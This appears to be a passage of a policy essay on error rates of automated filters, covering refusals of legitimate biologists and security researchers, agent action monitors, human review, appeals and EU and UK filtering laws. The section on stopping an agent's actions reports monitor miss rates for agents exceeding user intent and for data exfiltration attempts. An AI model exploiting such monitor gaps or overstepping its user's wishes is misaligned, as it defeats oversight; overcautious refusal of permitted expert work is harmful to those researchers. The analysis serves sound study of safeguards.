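An average refusal rate of 0.05% can hide a very high rate for a small group. At that average, a filter refuses 500 of every million requests. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests come from biologists who work on dangerous microbes, and half of the refusals go to them. The filter would then refuse one in four of their requests, while almost no one else would notice it. Each of these refusals would also cost more than $1, because a blocked vaccine researcher may lose days of work and can't solve the problem by choosing a different subject.

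Security researchers have a more severe version of the same problem. Someone testing a company's network with its permission may ask exactly the same question as an intruder. The two cases differ in who is asking and who owns the network, but the request may include neither fact. A classifier that reads only the text must then allow both requests or block both, wherever its threshold is set.

Developers have responded by exempting some users. When Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards in 2025, it made exemptions available to vetted customers with legitimate scientific uses, and OpenAI began a trusted-access programme for security professionals in 2026. These programmes are indirect evidence that wrongful refusals fall mainly on experts, since the companies would hardly need them otherwise. But it remains unclear what share of biologists' or security researchers' innocent requests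 the filters refuse.

Vetting users also produces errors, because an established laboratory can prove what it does more easily than a student, an independent researcher or a small hospital in a poor country can. If a law required strict filters and let companies exempt whomever they trusted, the people still wrongly refused would be those with legitimate work and few credentials.

### When the filter isn't good enough

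Withholding a model is the most cautious threshold, since the company then refuses every request from the general public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, though no law required the pause.

During such a pause, users lose whatever the new model can do that the released ones can't. Someone who wants help with an email loses almost nothing, while a scientist whose problem only the new model can solve loses much more. The pause is worthwhile if the harm from the misuse that the current filters would have missed outweighs those losses.

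A legal requirement could block a model's release without anyone deciding that the model should be withheld. If a statute required filters to catch 99% of dangerous requests and no filter could, a company would have to withhold its model, however small the remaining risk. A company that pauses by choice can resume when it thinks the balance of risks and benefits has changed, but under such a statute it would have to wait for a better filter or a new law.

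### What does a refusal prevent?

Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and switch off any filter that came with it. The best of these models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. A person whom a commercial service refuses may therefore get the same help elsewhere, either now or fairly soon.

Suppose a filter correctly refuses 100 people who intend serious harm, and 80 of them turn to an open-weight model. If that model is half as useful to them, the filter still prevents 60% of the extra harm that the commercial model would have made possible. If the open-weight model is just as useful, the filter prevents only 20%, which means five times as many wrongful refusals for the same amount of harm prevented as there would be if nobody had an alternative. Wrongly refused biologists can also switch, which reduces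 the harm of a false alarm, but they may get worse answers.

Filters therefore do the most good on capabilities that only the newest commercial models have. Even there, they may only delay misuse by months. How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Software companies can repair many security flaws in a few months, so a delay may prevent some attacks entirely, but defences against a new disease usually take longer to prepare. A mandate requiring every chatbot to refuse information already available from open-weight models would add wrongful refusals and prevent very little misuse.

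### Stopping an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending emails, and it can do damage that nobody intended. As of December 2026, no law appears to require a filter that checks each of an agent's actions. The EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop AI systems in certain high-risk uses, but it doesn't prescribe an automatic monitor. The EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Canada's bill regulates what chatbots communicate and how they behave towards users, but has no clause on what an agent does to somebody's files.

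Companies have built such monitors anyway. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before doing anything risky. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an alternative in which a classifier decides whether to allow an action. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check examines the flagged ones before the system blocks any.

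The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Together, the checks missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two checks also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out without permission.

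An error rate of 0.4% sounds low, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a task of *n* actions is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.004)^*n*

| Actions in the task | Average number of wrongful blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

To keep the chance of wrongly interrupting a 200-action task below 5%, the monitor could block only about one harmless action in 3,900, roughly a sixteenth of the 0.4% rate. If that error rate stays the same as agents take on longer tasks, the monitor will wrongly interrupt a larger share of them.

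Real errors are probably not independent. A monitor that mistakes one harmless upload for a leak will probably make the same mistake about the next upload to the same place. If all the wrongful blocks fell on one task in ten, those tasks would average eight blocks each and the rest would have none. The overall error rate would still be 0.4%, but only 10% of tasks would be affected instead of 55%. The error rate per action doesn't show this difference, so it would be more useful for developers to report the share of tasks with at least one wrongful block.

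Repeated checks also help to catch harm. If a harmful plan takes three recognisable steps and the monitor has a 17% chance of missing each, it would miss all three only about once in 200 tries, again assuming the misses are independent. That assumption is optimistic, because a monitor that misses the danger in one step may miss it in the next for the same reason.

False flags accumulate in the same way with chatbots. The estimate of a million wrongful police reports was based on the detector judging each user once. If it judged every message and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, someone who sent 200 harmless messages would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. Among a billion such users, it would flag about 180 million innocent people. A law that sets an error rate therefore has to specify whether the rate applies to messages, conversations or people.

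### Blocking, pausing or logging

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate would catch 83 of the 100 harmful actions in a million and wrongly flag about 4,000 harmless ones, or about 48 wrongful flags for each catch. The table uses invented costs to compare the effects of those 48 flags under different responses.

| Response | Cost of a wrongful flag | Cost per catch | Effect of a correct flag |
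|---|---|---|---|
| Log the action and continue | $0.25 to read the entry | $12 | The user can repair the damage later |
| Block the action, and let the agent try another way | $2 of delay | $96 | The action doesn't happen |
| Pause until the user confirms | $20, if the work waits overnight | $960 | The action doesn't happen if the user notices the problem |

Logging is enough when the user can undo the damage, as with most changes to a document, but it can't prevent an irreversible action, such as sending confidential files to a stranger. Blocking prevents the action without waiting for anyone, and in Claude Code the agent can then look for a safer way to continue. So although the earlier table gives a 55% chance of a blocked action, many of the affected tasks will still succeed.

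Pausing is the most disruptive response when the user is away, and it only works if someone reads the request properly. But unlike blocking, it lets the user overrule a mistake. Claude Code combines the two by asking the user to step in after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Spending $960 per catch may be cheap for a payment of $50,000, but it is far too much for an unwanted change to a holiday itinerary.

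The case for a legal mandate is weakest where an agent's mistakes hurt only the person who chose to use it, because that person can weigh the interruptions against the risk and choose a stricter or looser setting. The case is stronger where the agent can damage other people's computers, spend their money or publish their secrets, because its user may prefer speed to a stranger's safety. A law limited to those actions would also give the monitor far fewer harmless steps to judge, so it would not keep wrongly stopping an agent that was editing its user's files.

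## Can human review and appeals make up for a weak detector?

People often defend an inaccurate filter by saying that a person will check each flag before anyone acts on it. In the million-item example, the filter with a 1% false positive rate made 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrongful ones. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrongful ones, about 86 correct and 500 wrongful flags remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 15%.

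The detector flags harmful items at 90 times the rate of innocent ones, and the reviewer confirms correct flags at 19 times the rate of wrongful ones. Multiplying these gives a combined ratio of 1,710. Without review, the filter breaks even only if one correct flag does as much good as 111 wrongful flags do harm. With review, that number falls to 5.8. A second, equally accurate reviewer would leave 81 correct flags and 25 wrongful ones, a precision of 76%.

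This multiplication assumes that the checks err independently, meaning that an item that misled one check is no more likely than any other to mislead the next. If the 500 wrongful flags that survive the first review are pictures that anyone would misjudge, the second reviewer will confirm them all and precision will stay at about 15%.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Face recognition allows a direct test of human review because researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 volunteers without special training to judge 12 pairs of photographs each. Some pairs were true matches, and the rest showed different people whom four commercial programs could mistake for each other.

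The volunteers wrongly confirmed about 8.5% of the false matches that the programs would make only at a loose setting, and 21% of those that remained at a much stricter setting. The people whom strict software confuses do look alike, so its remaining mistakes are also the hardest for a person to spot. The volunteers confirmed only 67% of the true matches.

If the reviewer in the million-item example did no better than the volunteers on the hardest pairs, about 60 correct flags and 2,100 wrongful ones would remain, and precision would be under 3%. Trained examiners would probably do better, and the researchers had picked the most similar pairs. But the photographs were sharper than most that a reviewer sees at work.

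A stricter threshold is still worth using. At these rates, raising the threshold until the software makes a hundredth as many false matches would cut the number that people wrongly confirm to about a fortieth.

The volunteers didn't know what the software had decided, whereas a moderator usually knows that a machine flagged the item. Earlier research cited in *Power Echoes* (2026) found that moderators tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Suppose the reviewer in the example accepts 30% of flags without properly checking them and judges the rest as carefully as before. About 87 correct flags and 3,350 wrongful ones would remain, a precision of 2.5%.

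Reviewers may also defer more to a machine when it is too harsh, which is the error that hurts innocent users. In one randomised experiment, education experts corrected deliberately wrong scores on identical student work. When the score was too low, their corrected marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. When the score was too high, the label made no clear difference.

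Flags can improve human judgement too. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia, where software flags edits that are probably damaging, in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020). The software flags edits that score above fixed cut-offs, so the researchers could compare edits just above a cut-off with nearly identical ones just below it. Editors reversed the flagged edits more often, especially those by established contributors, whom they might otherwise have trusted. Other editors were also less likely to undo these reversals, which suggests that the flags led to better decisions.

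### When nearly every flag is wrong

A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next flag too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the 10% rate in advance.

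Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse. A vote cancels out random mistakes, but most students were making the same mistake. Correct flags are even rarer in the million-item example, where a reviewer with the same miss rate would confirm only 44 of the 90. But reviewers who expect false alarms also confirm fewer of them, which protects innocent users.

Epping and colleagues also tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous images. When participants gave probabilities instead, and the researchers used images with known answers to correct for participants' caution, pooled answers from nine people missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy cells. A platform could copy this by mixing items it has already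 checked into the review queue, although for child abuse material that would mean showing staff more of the material.

### What the reviewer can't see

Even a careful reviewer can't supply facts that the item leaves out. Somebody looking at the San Francisco father's photographs of his son would have no more information than the software had about why he took them. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) cites research showing that intent is also hard to judge from a short text without the surrounding conversation.

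*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which calls about possible neglect to investigate. They used a computer-generated risk score but could also look up the family records behind it. When the software miscalculated some of its inputs, this access let staff take the correct information into account, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

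A platform could show its reviewers the whole conversation, or ask the user for an explanation before deciding. Either would make the second check more independent of the first. But reading the whole conversation would reduce privacy further, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers on duty each day is:

> flags per day × time per flag ÷ time each reviewer spends reviewing per day

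Most of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers judged their 12 pairs within ten minutes, or about 50 seconds per pair. At that speed, a reviewer working six hours a day can check 432 flags. Reviewing a conversation might take five minutes, in which case the reviewer could check only 72 a day. For the table, we assume that one item in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter finds 90% of those.

| Items screened per day | False positive rate | Flags per day | Reviewers at 50 seconds per flag | Reviewers at 5 minutes per flag |
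|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 101,000 | 234 | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 10.1 million | 23,400 | 140,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 190,000 | 440 | 2,640 |

These numbers don't account for weekends, holidays or second opinions. But at 50 seconds per flag and a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers spend about 100 minutes for each harmful item they confirm, which many people would consider reasonable for finding child abuse material. Having strangers look at ten million private items a day, of which only 90,000 are harmful, is harder to justify. If the company doesn't review the flags, whoever receives them has to, such as the German prosecutors who are already working at capacity.

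A company with too few reviewers has to decide what to do with flags nobody has checked. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose software acts on unchecked alerts. When the team has time to check only 12% of the alerts, its false alarm rate is still 12.6%. Checking every alert cuts that rate to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss one in ten real attacks.

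Suppose reviewers can check 12% of the flags in the million-item example. If the filter acts on the rest, it still affects about 8,860 innocent items. If it takes no action on the rest, only about 60 innocent items are affected, but the number of catches falls to about 10. A law that requires "human review" without requiring enough reviewers could lead to either result.

### What appeals correct

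An appeal comes after the platform has acted, and only helps people who make one:

> share of errors corrected = share of wrongly affected people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose that people appeal 10% of the 500 wrongful flags the first reviewer upheld, and that 60% of those appeals succeed. The platform then corrects 30 errors, or 6%, and the other 470 people stay blocked or banned, so precision hardly changes. YouTube's dispute figures and the experiments on counter-notices suggest that low appeal rates are realistic.

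Easier appeals can help. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments to simplify how EU users report illegal content and challenge its decisions legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes. Reporting had taken 11 to 20 clicks and should now take two. If a simpler process doubled the share of wrongly affected people who appeal, and the same share of appeals succeeded, the platform would correct 12% of the errors in the example.

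Some harm remains even after a successful appeal. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, in October 2026. It is unclear whether software caused the suspension. But restoring an account can't recover the audience its posts would have had in the meantime, and a protest movement may have only a few days in which its posts matter.

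### What Europe's reversal figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decisions without going to court, by complaining to the platform or by taking the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

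The latest figure from one of these bodies, Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, is even higher. The centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases in which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

A high reversal rate on appeal doesn't show that a platform gets most of its decisions wrong, because people who think they are right are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals but only one in 1,000 of the others, there will be 2,000 justified appeals and 990 unjustified ones. Perfect reviewers would reverse 67% of the appealed decisions, even though only 1% of the removals were wrong. If 20% of the removals were wrong and users appealed every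 removal, the reversal rate would be only 20%.

The 74% also combines opposite mistakes, because users can complain about harmful posts that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, separates them:

| What the user challenged | Cases decided after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
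| A decision to leave content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of the reversals in that period were therefore of decisions to leave content up. The later rise to 74% may partly reflect a growing number of fraud complaints. In more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left up reported scams, the centre found that the content broke the platform's rules 86% of the time, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*.

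These percentages also leave out *default decisions*, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't supply the content. They made up 72% of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Including them would raise the reversal rate to 88%, even though nobody examined the posts involved. Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items that the centre requested in the year to September 2026. Users who win may still not benefit, because the decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they carry them out.

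Some reversals reflect only disagreement between reviewers. Koshy (2024) notes in *Venire* that moderators on the same team disagree at "modest, but concerning rates". Barnoy compared judgments of the same rude or abusive comments by 863 users of an American publisher's comment sections, the publisher's AI system and its professional moderators. The users would have published about two thirds of the comments, and their choices matched the AI's more closely than the professionals'. If two equally good reviewers disagree about 15% of posts, sending all of one's decisions to the other will reverse 15% of them, whoever is right.

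Even so, platforms reversed nearly 50 million of their own decisions, which is a large number. But the figures are weak evidence about legal mandates, because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own rules.

### Before or after the platform acts?

Human review before action works for decisions that can wait. A platform with enough reviewers can usually take a day to check a flag before it closes an account or redirects a video's income. Appeals are much slower. Those handled by Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026. The law allows up to 90 days in normal cases, according to the centre's first *Transparency Report* (2025).

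Human review that takes even an hour can come too late when someone is broadcasting an attack live or an intimate picture is spreading through a school. In such cases, the platform can hide the item immediately and have a person check it afterwards, much as Discord had intended to pause uploads. This spares innocent users a permanent penalty, but everyone the detector wrongly flags still gets a temporary one.

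In the million-item example, if harm builds up steadily, hiding flagged items before review does more good than harm only if an hour of a harmful item being online is more than 111 times as bad as an hour of an innocent item being hidden. A longer queue doesn't change this threshold, because the harm prevented and the harm done increase in proportion. An intimate picture might well meet the threshold, but an insulting comment probably wouldn't. For permanent removal after a good review, the threshold is only 5.8, so a filter may be accurate enough to choose which items people review but too weak to justify hiding those items in the meantime.

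## What error rates do existing laws allow?

None of the main European and British filtering laws sets a maximum false positive rate. They instead require effort, adequacy or evidence, and leave a company, a court or a regulator to decide how many false positives are acceptable.

### Copyright in the EU

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they meet several conditions. One is that they make "best efforts" to keep unlicensed works off their services once rights holders have supplied the necessary information. The wording on lawful uploads is stricter, since cooperation between platforms and rights holders "shall not result in the prevention of the availability" of uploads that don't infringe copyright, including quotations, criticism and parodies. Read literally, the article lets a platform that made best efforts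 miss some infringing uploads but doesn't let it block any lawful ones, and no real filter can guarantee that it will never block a lawful upload.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty, arguing that it would restrict free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the court upheld Article 17 but read it narrowly. It confirmed that platforms must try to block infringing uploads but must ensure that lawful ones stay available. The court said a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate freedom of expression. It also held that platforms can't be required to block an upload if they would have to assess its content independently to find it unlawful.

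The judges didn't say what counts as adequate. The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had proposed barring automatic filters for any type of work where their false positive rate was significant, but he gave no number either. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about YouTube's Content ID, citing the 0.35% of claims reversed or the audit's 45% over-enforcement rate.

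The European Commission's 2021 guidance on Article 17 recommends limiting automatic blocking, in principle, to uploads that are "manifestly infringing". Platforms can use this standard to decide which uploads to leave to people, but the guidance sets no limit on how often their software may misclassify an upload.

### Germany's fifteen seconds

Germany turned Article 17 into rules that software can apply. Under its 2021 law on platforms' copyright liability, a filter may not automatically block an upload that the law presumes to be permitted. To qualify, the upload must combine the borrowed material with other content and use less than half of the original work, although the half-work limit doesn't apply to pictures. It must also either be a "minor use" or carry the uploader's declaration that the use is lawful. A minor use makes little or no money and stays within these limits:

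| Type of work | Most that counts as a minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Sound recording | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

An upload presumed lawful stays online while the platform considers any complaint, which it must decide within a week. But the platform must block the upload immediately if a trusted rights holder, after one of its employees has checked the upload, declares that the presumption is wrong and that the upload is seriously damaging the work's commercial value.

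These limits change which errors the filter makes but don't cap the error rate. Suppose a filter finds 1,000 uploads that contain part of a film. Of these, 300 are short clips, 240 of them lawful, and 700 are longer extracts, 70 of them lawful. If the platform blocked every match, it would wrongly block 310 uploads. If it left the short clips up, it would wrongly block 70 and miss 60 infringing clips. Leaving the short clips up would prevent four wrongful blocks for each infringing clip missed, so it would do more good than harm unless one such clip does more than four times as much harm as one wrongful block. The law also reduces the harm from these clips by making platforms pay authors for uses it presumes to be lawful.

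A platform can apply the 15-second limit without working out whether a clip is a joke, and a court can check that the platform applied it. But length is a crude guide to whether a use is lawful. A critic may need 40 seconds of a scene, and would then have to know to declare the use lawful. Meanwhile, someone who has lawfully been refused a licence can still post the best ten seconds of a football match.

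### "To the maximum extent possible"

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse would require detection technology to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning it must "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". The temporary exemption for voluntary scanning contains the same phrase, and also requires companies to correct the consequences of occasional errors without delay.

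How strict this standard is depends on the technology. If the best available software for finding new abuse images wrongly flags 6% of innocent pictures, then 6% may be the lowest rate possible. The standard therefore allows the most errors where detectors are least accurate. The word "sufficiently" might exclude such a detector, but the proposal doesn't say what the detector must be sufficient for.

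The phrase also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. A company can't minimise both at once. If it minimises their sum, it treats a missed abuse image as no worse than a false alarm. In the bell-curve model used earlier, with one harmful item in 10,000, the better detector makes the fewest total errors when it catches only 38 of 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 8 innocent ones. The weaker detector makes the fewest when it flags practically nothing. If one catch is worth ten wrongful flags, the better detector should catch 61 harmful items and wrongly flag 97 innocent ones.

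As another safeguard, the proposal would require the authority to find, before issuing a detection order, that the reasons for it outweigh the harm to the people affected. This is close to the break-even test, but the authority would have to choose all the values itself.

### Publishing the error rate

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to regularly publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which could reveal that a filter works well in German but badly in Maltese. Small companies are generally exempt.

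The duty is only to publish, so a platform that reports a terrible error rate has complied with it, although the figure may embarrass the company or help a regulator with a different case. The Act itself doesn't define accuracy or error, so a platform could publish a figure as flattering as the "99% accurate" in the first example. The Commission has since prescribed a common reporting template, which makes reports easier to compare but doesn't make any particular figure unlawful.

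### British codes and British orders

Ofcom can bring about automated detection in two ways. The first is through its codes of practice, which since March 2025 have recommended that certain services match public images against lists of known child abuse images and check public posts for links to such material.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a broader measure, described in its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). ("CSEA" stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) Companies would assess whether technology exists that is "sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias" to find several kinds of harmful content, and would use it if so. Under a standard like this, the company decides what is sufficient, and Ofcom can disagree later. Ofcom's measures on abuse images, adopted in November 2026, came out of the same consultation. The Online Safety Act doesn't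 allow a code to recommend software that analyses private content.

A *Technology Notice* is a much more forceful order that requires a particular company to use a particular technology against terrorist or child abuse content for up to three years. For child abuse, it can cover private messages. Ofcom or its appointee must have accredited the technology as meeting "minimum standards of accuracy". Ofcom can instead order the company to do its best to develop or find technology against child abuse that meets those standards.

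Ofcom issued no such orders in 2025 because the standards didn't exist yet, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) came out on 4 September. The marks described below are the ones Ofcom recommended in the draft it published in May, and the minister, who approves the standards, could have changed them.

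### How the British scoring works

Developers who want accreditation submit evidence under four principles, which the draft divides into 16 objectives:

| Principle | What the developer has to show | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Thorough tests on suitable data, with consistent results that experts have checked where possible | 30% |
| Fairness | Efforts to find and reduce bias, and decisions that people can understand | 30% |
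| Robustness | Reliable operation, recovery from failures and resistance to attempts to fool the software | 30% |
| Maintainability | Plans for updates, monitoring, data management and customer feedback | 10% |

Each objective has a set of questions. An assessor gives an answer 5 points if the evidence is "robust and comprehensive", 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or seems misleading. The score is:

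> points received ÷ (5 × number of questions) × 100

Weak evidence counts for little because the gap between 1 and 5 points is large. A developer who offered limited evidence on every question would score 20 and fail. The table shows the pass marks and how many answers need full marks to pass if all the others receive 1 point.

| What the assessor scores | Pass mark | Answers that need full marks |
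|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 80 | Three quarters |
| Every other objective | 40 | One quarter |
| Each principle | 60 | Half |
| Overall, using the weights | 60 | No additional requirement |

A technology must score at least 60 on every principle, so its weighted average can't be below 60. The overall pass mark and the weights therefore never affect whether a technology passes.

### A compulsory test with no maximum

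The performance metrics objective requires developers to evaluate the false positive rate, whereas Ofcom's 2025 draft code addressed the share of flags that are wrong. But the accuracy standards set no maximum false positive rate and no minimum detection rate.

Developers earn marks mostly for good evidence about their technology's errors. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent items and another wrongly flags 5%, and both developers have tested them equally well. On a million items of which 100 are harmful, the first would make about 100 wrongful flags and the second about 50,000. The scoring formula doesn't distinguish between them. An assessor could still use their own judgement to mark down the second, because the developer must also use the results to show that the technology suits its intended setting.

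Under Ofcom's illustrative questions, a developer could also, on the arithmetic alone, pass the performance metrics objective while scoring 0 on the question that requires its false positive rate. The objective has five questions, so the pass mark of 80 requires 20 of 25 points. A developer needs full marks on at least four questions to reach that total, but can score 0 on the fifth. In practice, a developer that couldn't report its false positive rate, which is part of the first question on overall performance, would probably also struggle with the second, on situations where false alarms are more common. Ofcom may also change the questions before the scheme opens. It could close this gap by making the first question a condition of passing.

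The assessor also leaves out of the score any question that developers have a valid reason for being unable to answer. Developers of child abuse detectors often can't see the images used to train or test their software, so this rule could remove two of the three fairness objectives, on bias and on data processing. The fairness score would then depend entirely on whether people can understand the software's decisions, and the software could pass without evidence that it treats different groups alike.

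The draft doesn't tie accreditation to a threshold either. A developer could report excellent results at a high threshold, and a company could later run the same product at a lower one. Ofcom's examples of evidence include how the developer sets thresholds, which helps, but the reported error rate would mean little unless an order also specified the threshold. Ofcom can also order a company that already uses accredited technology to use it "more effectively", which could mean lowering the threshold.

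### Why Ofcom set no maximum

Ofcom argues that it can't know at accreditation which service will use a technology or for what content. The standards also have to cover very different products, from image matching to software that looks for terrorist propaganda, where context matters much more. Ofcom therefore plans to wait until it considers an order against a particular company to decide whether a technology is proportionate.

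The break-even formula supports the first part of this argument. Suppose the detector catches everything harmful, and each catch does as much good as ten wrongful flags do harm. The highest tolerable false positive rate is then about 10% on an app where one item in 100 is harmful, but about 0.003% on a service where one in 370,000 is. A single maximum loose enough for the app would be almost useless on the other service.

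The later decision covers nearly everything in the formula. Under the Act, Ofcom must consider how common the illegal content is on the service, how severe its harm is, how the technology would affect free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would significantly reduce that content. Ofcom must also commission a report from an independent expert, warn the company and hear its response. According to its guidance, Ofcom also expects to look at evidence on false positives and may arrange tests of whether the technology suits the service.

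But the Act doesn't say how to weigh these factors, so there may be no numerical limit at the second stage either. Ofcom could approve a filter that makes ten wrongful flags for each correct one, and reject a similar filter on a different service. Both decisions might be right, but outsiders couldn't tell unless Ofcom published its estimates.

Ofcom also wanted the standards to be "no higher than is necessary", because it can't order the use of any technology if none passes. This is a weaker reason. Ofcom itself accepts that if every applicant failed, probably none of their products was accurate enough. The accreditation requirement would then be working as Parliament intended.

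### What the critics wanted

Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group and the Internet Society, which campaign on privacy and internet freedom, wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment. The social network X wanted Ofcom to consider conflicts with privacy law during accreditation too, and to keep evaluating technology on X itself rather than on hypothetical services. Ofcom replied that such assessments require a specific service and should be made when deciding whether to issue an order.

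That is reasonable for most effects on users, but some risks come with the product. For example, respondents warned that attackers might reconstruct images from certain fingerprints, and that existing lists include fingerprints of innocent material. An accreditor could examine the first risk without knowing who will use the software. Ofcom believes its security objectives cover part of this, and says that when it issues an order, it could specify which list the company must use.

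The critics won some changes after the consultation. Ofcom required a technology to pass every objective, raised the pass mark for performance metrics above the others, and required evidence on false positives. Previously, a strong result on one objective could more easily have made up for a weak result on another.

FIPR (2026), a British think tank on internet policy, also asked Ofcom to include in its work plan a regular independent audit of whether the accuracy criteria work. Better scoring can't replace this audit, because only results from real services can show whether technologies with high scores make fewer mistakes than those with low ones.

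### Who should run the tests?

Ofcom originally suggested a second stage, in which it or a contractor would test each technology on the same material. It dropped this stage from its final advice, partly because of the cost and partly because it might discourage developers from applying.

Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated the costs of both versions:

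| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| With independent testing | £1.2–9.3 million | £340,000–1.1 million |
| Audit of developers' evidence only | £233,000–1.8 million | £146,000–628,000 |

Testing would add £7.5 million to first-year costs, based on the difference between the two high estimates. That is a lot for an accreditation scheme with an expected 40 to 80 applicants, but little compared with the harm a wrong error rate could do. Suppose a developer reported that its product wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent items, but independent tests found that it flags 0.02%. A service that screens a billion items a day would then make about 100,000 more wrongful flags daily than the reported rate implied. If each did £1 of harm, these extra flags would do £7.5 million of harm in 75 days.

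PUBLIC's other concerns are stronger, but they apply only to testing how much abuse material a filter misses. Few organisations can lawfully handle child abuse images, and testing with them needs a highly secure facility. Measuring the false positive rate requires only innocent material, which is much easier to obtain and store. Ofcom could have tested for false positives independently and relied on developers' evidence for misses.

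Ofcom gives a good argument for doing so, though it makes the argument for a different purpose. Some respondents wanted developers to test their products on standard datasets. Ofcom replied that it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly, without processing that artificially improved the results. The same doubt applies to tests on datasets that developers choose themselves.

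Some independent checks remain. Under Ofcom's illustrative questions, a developer needs independent verification to get full marks for overall performance, and independent evaluations to get full marks for handling difficult cases. It can miss full marks on only one of the five questions, so it would need at least one of these checks. But it could presumably choose who did the checking.

PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up, and each accreditation to take 4 to 9 months. If work began when the government published the standards, the first technology would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

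### The laws compared

The British standards contain the most numbers, but those numbers are used to grade evidence. Germany's numbers apply directly to uploads, but they limit the length or size of an extract, not the error rate.

| Law or proposal | Key words or figures | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive, Article 17 | "Best efforts" against infringement, with no blocking of lawful uploads | An aspiration, backed by a complaints process |
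| Court of Justice, C-401/19 | The filter must "distinguish adequately" | An aspiration that courts can enforce |
| German copyright law | 15 seconds, 160 characters, 125 kilobytes | A number, for the size of the extract |
| EU child abuse proposal of 2022 | Limit errors "to the maximum extent possible" | An aspiration |
| EU Digital Services Act | "Indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" | A disclosure |
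| Ofcom's 2025 code proposals | "Sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias" | An aspiration that companies first interpret themselves |
| British accuracy standards, May 2026 draft | Pass marks of 80, 60 and 40 | A process for judging evidence |

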